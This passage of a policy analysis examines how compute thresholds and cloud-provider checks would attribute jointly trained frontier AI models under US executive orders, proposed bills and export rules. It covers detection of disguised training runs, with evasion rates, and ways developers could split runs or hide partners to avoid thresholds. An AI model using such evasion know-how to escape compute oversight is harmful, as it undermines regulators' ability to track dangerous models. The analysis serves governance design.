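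The proposal depended on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, 2026), and the Bureau does not appear to have finalised the rule.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 doesn't depend on counting compute. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for 30 days before deployment. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes this framework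 as voluntary. For a jointly trained model, the practical question would be which partner can give the government access and has the other partners' permission to do so.

Federal oversight has since become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three serious bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

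A bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July definitions may not be final.

In July, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Lori Trahan's office, defined a frontier developer as any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained, or initiated training of, a model above 10^26 operations. The summary includes no condition about how much computing power the entity itself used, so all four partners would be covered if they all took part in the training. "Entity" may also be broader than "person" in the state laws, since it isn't expressly limited to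 nongovernmental organisations, but a group of companies without a legal form might not be an entity.

The bill's higher tiers depend partly on spending. The text in *The FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, combines a developer with its affiliates over the previous 36 months. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, gives the thresholds for a large frontier developer as more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.

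A venture with two equal parents remains a problem. Suppose P and Q's company has spent $700 million on AI and each parent has spent another $400 million separately. If P controls the company, P and the company have together spent $1.1 billion, enough for the large tier if they also meet the revenue test. If neither parent controls it, the company's own $700 million is too little. Even with $2 billion of spending, the company would not reach the large tier until it had more than $50 million in revenue.

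The other two bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by three members of the House. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The partner that wanted to release a joint model would presumably have to apply, which would be closer to the European approach of finding the provider. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so partners could still have to work out whether each of them had "used" the compute in a joint run.

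## What a cloud provider can see of a joint run

Most proposals would have cloud providers apply the regulator's counting rule, because they know who rents large numbers of chips. But most attribution questions depend on facts such as who the partners are and who will keep the weights. These facts are in the partners' contracts, which the provider may never see.

### What the records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* lists the information that providers held about their customers in early 2024, based partly on interviews and privacy policies. The third column below applies the list to joint runs, which the paper does not do.

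| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal about a joint run | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login times and internet addresses | Yes | The account holder, usually the payer, and perhaps other partners' staff | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the run could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Which chips worked together, and whether the job looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
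| Activity inside each machine | Some providers | A closer estimate of the FLOP | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | – | – |

None of these records shows what the partners have agreed among themselves. If A holds the account, the provider can't tell that A has promised B a copy of the weights, or that C will refund a fifth of the bill. The provider also can't see work done on anyone else's machines. It measures the data entering and leaving its own machines, and a large transfer may suggest that outside machines took part in a run, but it could equally be a dataset or a backup.

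The provider's most reliable record is the number of chip-hours, because the bill depends on it. The hardware method converts this number into an upper limit on the compute used in any one run, since the customer may have used some of the hours for other work.

*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer might do part of a run with one provider and continue it with another. At 50% utilisation, for example, 26,000 H100s would take 90 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A customer that rented them for 20 days would use only 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the size of the cluster would still suggest a very large run.

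### Recognising a training run

Providers may be able to tell training from other work without reading the customer's code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine types of chip and taught a program to recognise training. It classified 98.2% of cases correctly, but only 43–87% of cases from the hardest types of disguised job left out of its training data.

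Measurements from outside the chip can also show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A regulator could take such measurements without relying on the operator's software, which matters when the owner of the machines is also a partner in the run.

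*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre that takes at least two readings a second. At sites whose operators had declared they were only running finished models, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same training result by 93–267%.

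False alarms are a problem if a provider checks every job. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that weren't training. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were training, it would flag about 49 of them, along with about 29 that weren't. Providers could avoid most of these errors by checking only customers with enough chips for a very large run, as *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests.

Better detection helps with only part of the attribution problem. It can show that a customer who claimed to be running a finished model was training a new one, but not how many parties own the run, because ownership doesn't affect how much power a chip draws.

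### One account, several accounts or a grant

The counting rules a provider can apply depend on how the partners obtain the chips. Suppose first that A rents all the chips for the run it shares with B, C and D. The provider's records show 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP under A's name, and unless the provider asks further questions, it will add all of it to A's total. This single-party count is correct only if the regulator attributes the whole run to the account holder. Under any other rule, the provider needs a declaration naming the other partners. Payments from B or logins from C's offices might make the provider suspect a joint run, but B could be A's customer, and C's staff could be contractors.

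If each partner instead has its own account with the same provider, the provider records 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16 × 10^26 FLOP for the four accounts. It therefore applies the pro rata count by default, perhaps without knowing that the run is joint. Traffic between the accounts may reveal the connection. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, communication between machines indicates that they are working on the same job, even if nobody can identify the job. The provider could then apply the full count to the partners that rent chips, but it would still miss a fifth partner that wrote the code and had no account.

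*Governing Through the Cloud* says a provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres. If the partners use different providers, however, each sees only one part of the run. The paper proposes that providers exchange information in a form that protects customers' secrets, but warns that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise antitrust problems.

A public supercomputing centre may have no paying customer, but it usually has a grant application in which the applicants have to explain what they want to train and who will do the work. The centre may therefore know more about the partners than a commercial provider would. If the grant goes to a collaboration, as with BLOOM, the centre can also use its own records to treat the group as one party. But a centre that donates machine time is itself a participant, so under a pro rata count by chip-hours it might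 have to attribute most of the compute to itself.

*Governing Through the Cloud* raises a related concern about companies such as Google that train models in their own data centres, and about developers with close financial ties to their cloud provider. In both cases, the provider and the developer benefit from rapid progress, so they have a reason to agree on false reports, and the paper recommends outside scrutiny. Outside scrutiny would also make sense for a public computing centre whose engineers help with the training.

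| Rule | A rents everything | Each partner has an account with the same provider | A public centre grants the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | Declaration | Records may identify partners that rent chips; declaration for the others | Application may name the partners; declaration for changes |
| Pro rata count by chip-hours | Records for the total; declaration for the shares | Records | Records, if the centre supplied all the chips |
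| Weight holder | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration, perhaps in the application |
| Coordinator | Account holder by default; declaration if it is somebody else | Declaration | Grant holder by default |
| Group as a party | Declaration | Declaration | Records, if the group holds the grant |

In every arrangement, the provider needs a declaration to know who will hold the weights, because the weights don't exist yet when it does its checks. Even after training, a record of a large download wouldn't show who else received a copy.

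### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers and report certain training runs.

The proposal defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. Joint ventures and groups count as entities, so a consortium could be the customer if it signed the contract itself. If A signed instead, only A would be the customer, whatever it had agreed with the other three.

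The provider would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%. The Bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. Partners in a training run usually don't own one another, so if partner A holds the account, partner B's owners usually don't count as beneficial owners of A.

Forming a joint company would only partly solve this. If the partners owned it in proportion to their compute, C and D would have stakes of 20% and 10%, below the 25% threshold. A and B would be above it, but a beneficial owner has to be an individual, so the provider would look for the people who controlled A's and B's stakes. If A were a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, the provider might find only managers with substantial control.

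Under the proposal, foreign customers would have to give their name, address, contact details, and means and source of payment. The payment information could reveal a partner that quietly covers the bill. Customers would also have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, but not when a new partner joined a training run.

A provider would have to report a training run if a transaction could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning that it had happened. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that such a transaction has happened, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring the signs. The Bureau planned to set the technical conditions for these models separately and mentioned a compute threshold as one possibility. The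 report would include the estimated number of operations for the whole run, its expected dates and the security of the weights, but the provider would not have to give each partner's share of the operations.

The proposal addresses training on another's behalf, since it covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". In one example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the transaction becomes reportable when the model turns out to be more powerful than planned. In another, the American company trains the model on machines in a third company's building, and the American company has to report, not the building's owner. The proposal also covers an American company that invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits.

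The definitions, identity checks and reporting provisions don't mention accounts shared by independent partners. Suppose A, B and C are American, A holds the account, and D is a foreign company that will receive a copy of the weights. The training is arguably "for" D as well as A. But A could reply that it is training the model for itself, and that the rules exempt an account whose customer and beneficial owners are all American. The proposal doesn't settle which argument is right.

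The Bureau does not appear to have finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order that was the basis for the duty to report training runs, but the identity checks rest mainly on an order from January 2021.

### Later rules on remote access

Newer American measures concern who can use advanced chips over the internet. The Bureau never enforced the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, so the relevant one is the November 2026 licensing rule for data centres that serve companies based in China and certain other places.

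That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers direct or indirect access "to or for" such a company, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The wording could cover a Chinese partner that works through A's account. It is less clear whether the rule covers a partner that receives the finished weights but never uses the chips.

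The choice between a full count and a pro rata count could also matter here. Suppose D is a Chinese company with a 10% share in a run on 2,000 H100s. The whole cluster has a total processing performance of about 31.6 million, well above the threshold of 12 million, but a tenth of it has only 3.2 million. The operator would have to decide whether the entire cluster is working "for" D.

Data centre operators must check whether people or companies in the listed places own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. As with the 2024 proposal, this check may miss a partner in the run that does not own or control the customer. Operators also have to watch for changes. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement can apply after the chips have arrived, if the data centre later starts serving the companies concerned above the threshold. A Chinese partner that joined halfway through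 a run could therefore create a licensing problem for an operator that did not know it had joined.

Congress is considering a lighter measure. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill in June that would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill might encourage a provider to report an undeclared partner it had noticed, but it would not require customers to declare their partners.

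### One identifier for each run

The procedure below would fill some of these gaps. Parts of it draw on the 2024 proposal and *Governing Through the Cloud*, but it does not appear in this form in any government proposal or published scheme.

1. Before renting chips for a run that will exceed a set size, the partners register it with the regulator and receive an identifier.
2. They declare every partner and its role, the compute each expects to supply, the providers they will use, and everyone who will receive the weights or can demand a copy.
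3. Every provider attaches the identifier to the jobs that belong to the run and records their compute.
4. The provider that expects to supply the most compute becomes the lead provider. It checks the partners' identities, adds up the compute and compares the result with the declaration.
5. The partners report changes within 15 days, but nobody new may receive the weights before passing the checks.
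6. When training ends, the lead provider records the final total and the regulator keeps the file.

Suppose A and B rent their chips from one provider, C from another and D from a third. The first provider sees 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, the second 0.32 × 10^26 and the third 0.16 × 10^26. The identifier lets the lead provider add these up to a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator can use the same file for any of the counting rules and for national statistics.

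The lead provider would learn how much its customers buy from competitors, which the customers might not want it to know. To avoid this, the other providers could send their figures to the regulator, which would give the lead provider only the total. If the lead provider is also a partner in the run, as Nvidia presumably will be in its project with Mistral, somebody independent should check its figures.

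Egan and Heim recommend that governments design customer checks with industry and limit the burden on developers that aren't working on frontier models. A high minimum run size would remove most of that burden. If partners had to register only runs above 10^25 FLOP, neither BLOOM nor Apertus would have needed an identifier. But the minimum would have to apply to the whole run, because otherwise each partner could stay below it.

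Technology could eventually make the declarations easier to check. Some chips have a protected area that can prove facts about a job without revealing the code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that organisations supplying compute, data and software could use such tools to train a model together without sharing trade secrets and to produce a record that would show any tampering. In 2024 these methods still needed testing under commercial conditions.

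### If the declaration is false

A cloud provider can catch a false statement about the amount or type of computing relatively easily. If A declares 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP but rents enough chips for three times as much, the provider can see the difference from the bill. If A claims to be only serving a finished model but is actually training, the provider has a good chance of recognising the training with the detection methods described above.

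The provider is much less likely to find a hidden partner. Suppose A registers as the only developer but has secretly agreed to give B the weights. If B never pays the provider or logs in, nothing in the records contradicts A's registration. The lead provider would apply the right checks to A and none to B.

The regulator might discover the agreement later, for example when B starts selling a model it had no visible means of training. The file would then show what A had declared and when. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists investigation after an incident among the main reasons to keep records. A penalty for lying would also help. The 2024 proposal prohibited false statements to the Commerce Department, including those made indirectly through someone else, which could cover a customer that misled its provider.

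Partners might still take the risk if B would fail the checks anyway. The procedure works best for partners who are willing to obey the rules but have no standard way to tell several providers that they are working together. It would also make deliberate concealment easier to punish, because A could no longer claim that nobody had asked.

### If the contributors are anonymous

The organiser of a network with open membership, like the one that trained Covenant-72B, could not list every partner. It could still register the run, declare its own role, publish the identifier and report the total compute from the network's records.

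Contributors that rent chips could give the identifier to their cloud provider. The provider would have the customer's real name, while the network might have only a pseudonym. Together they could match the pseudonym to the name, but contributors using their own machines would remain unidentified.

Checking every contributor may not be worth the effort. The minimum for a Covenant-72B contributor was eight B200 chips, which could perform about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation. More than 340 such contributors would have to run for a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP. It would make more sense to check the organiser closely and identify only the largest contributors.

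It is harder to declare who holds the weights. Every participant in Covenant-72B had the current model during training, so an accurate declaration would have to say that the recipients were unknown. If the model needed strict checks, a regulator might refuse to register the run without knowing who the recipients were. If the network had no organiser, there would be nobody to register the run or for the regulator to refuse.

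### Does decentralised training defeat thresholds?

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that spreading training over many sites could make compute thresholds ineffective. If customer checks are based on a compute threshold, he says, developers know exactly how to avoid them. They could divide a run among enough data centres to stay below the threshold at each one. That might take three or four sites, or in an extreme case millions.

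Ball expects the technology to improve because almost everybody in AI would benefit from it. Large companies could combine data centres where no single site can get enough electricity. Universities could pool their chips, and Chinese developers could make better use of the limited supply that export controls leave them. But he considers the extreme case unlikely, and when he wrote the essay it was uncertain whether training would work across different companies' data centres or different types of chip.

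Many independent contributors have since trained single models together over the internet, but these runs are still small. Covenant-72B, the largest as of March 2026, would have needed about 20 times as much compute to reach the European threshold for systemic risk and about 200 times as much to reach 10^26 operations. For now, open networks don't offer a practical way around the highest thresholds.

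This may not last. If the largest runs kept growing as fast as they did in the about 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they would reach 10^26 FLOP around mid-2029. Two runs are too few for a reliable forecast, but a law passed today could easily still be in force then.

The size of open networks is also weak evidence about a company that divides a run among a few large commercial data centres. How well Ball's argument works for such a company depends on what the threshold applies to. If it applies to each data centre, dividing the run is enough to avoid the checks. If it applies to a customer's total with one provider, the developer needs several providers, or partners with accounts of their own. If it applies to the model, as in the European and state laws, dividing the run doesn't change the developer's duties, but it makes a breach harder to notice.

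A shared identifier would link the parts of a run that its partners declared. For undeclared runs, each provider would have to recognise training on its own machines and compare findings with other providers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider hosting it. It would therefore be less reliable against the hardest disguises, for which detection results are weaker.

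Customer checks would not cover partners that own their chips. Ball estimates that most universities have a few hundred GPUs at best. If each had 300 H100s and they could work together at 50% utilisation, 22 universities could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Each would contribute less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and no cloud provider would have a record of the run.
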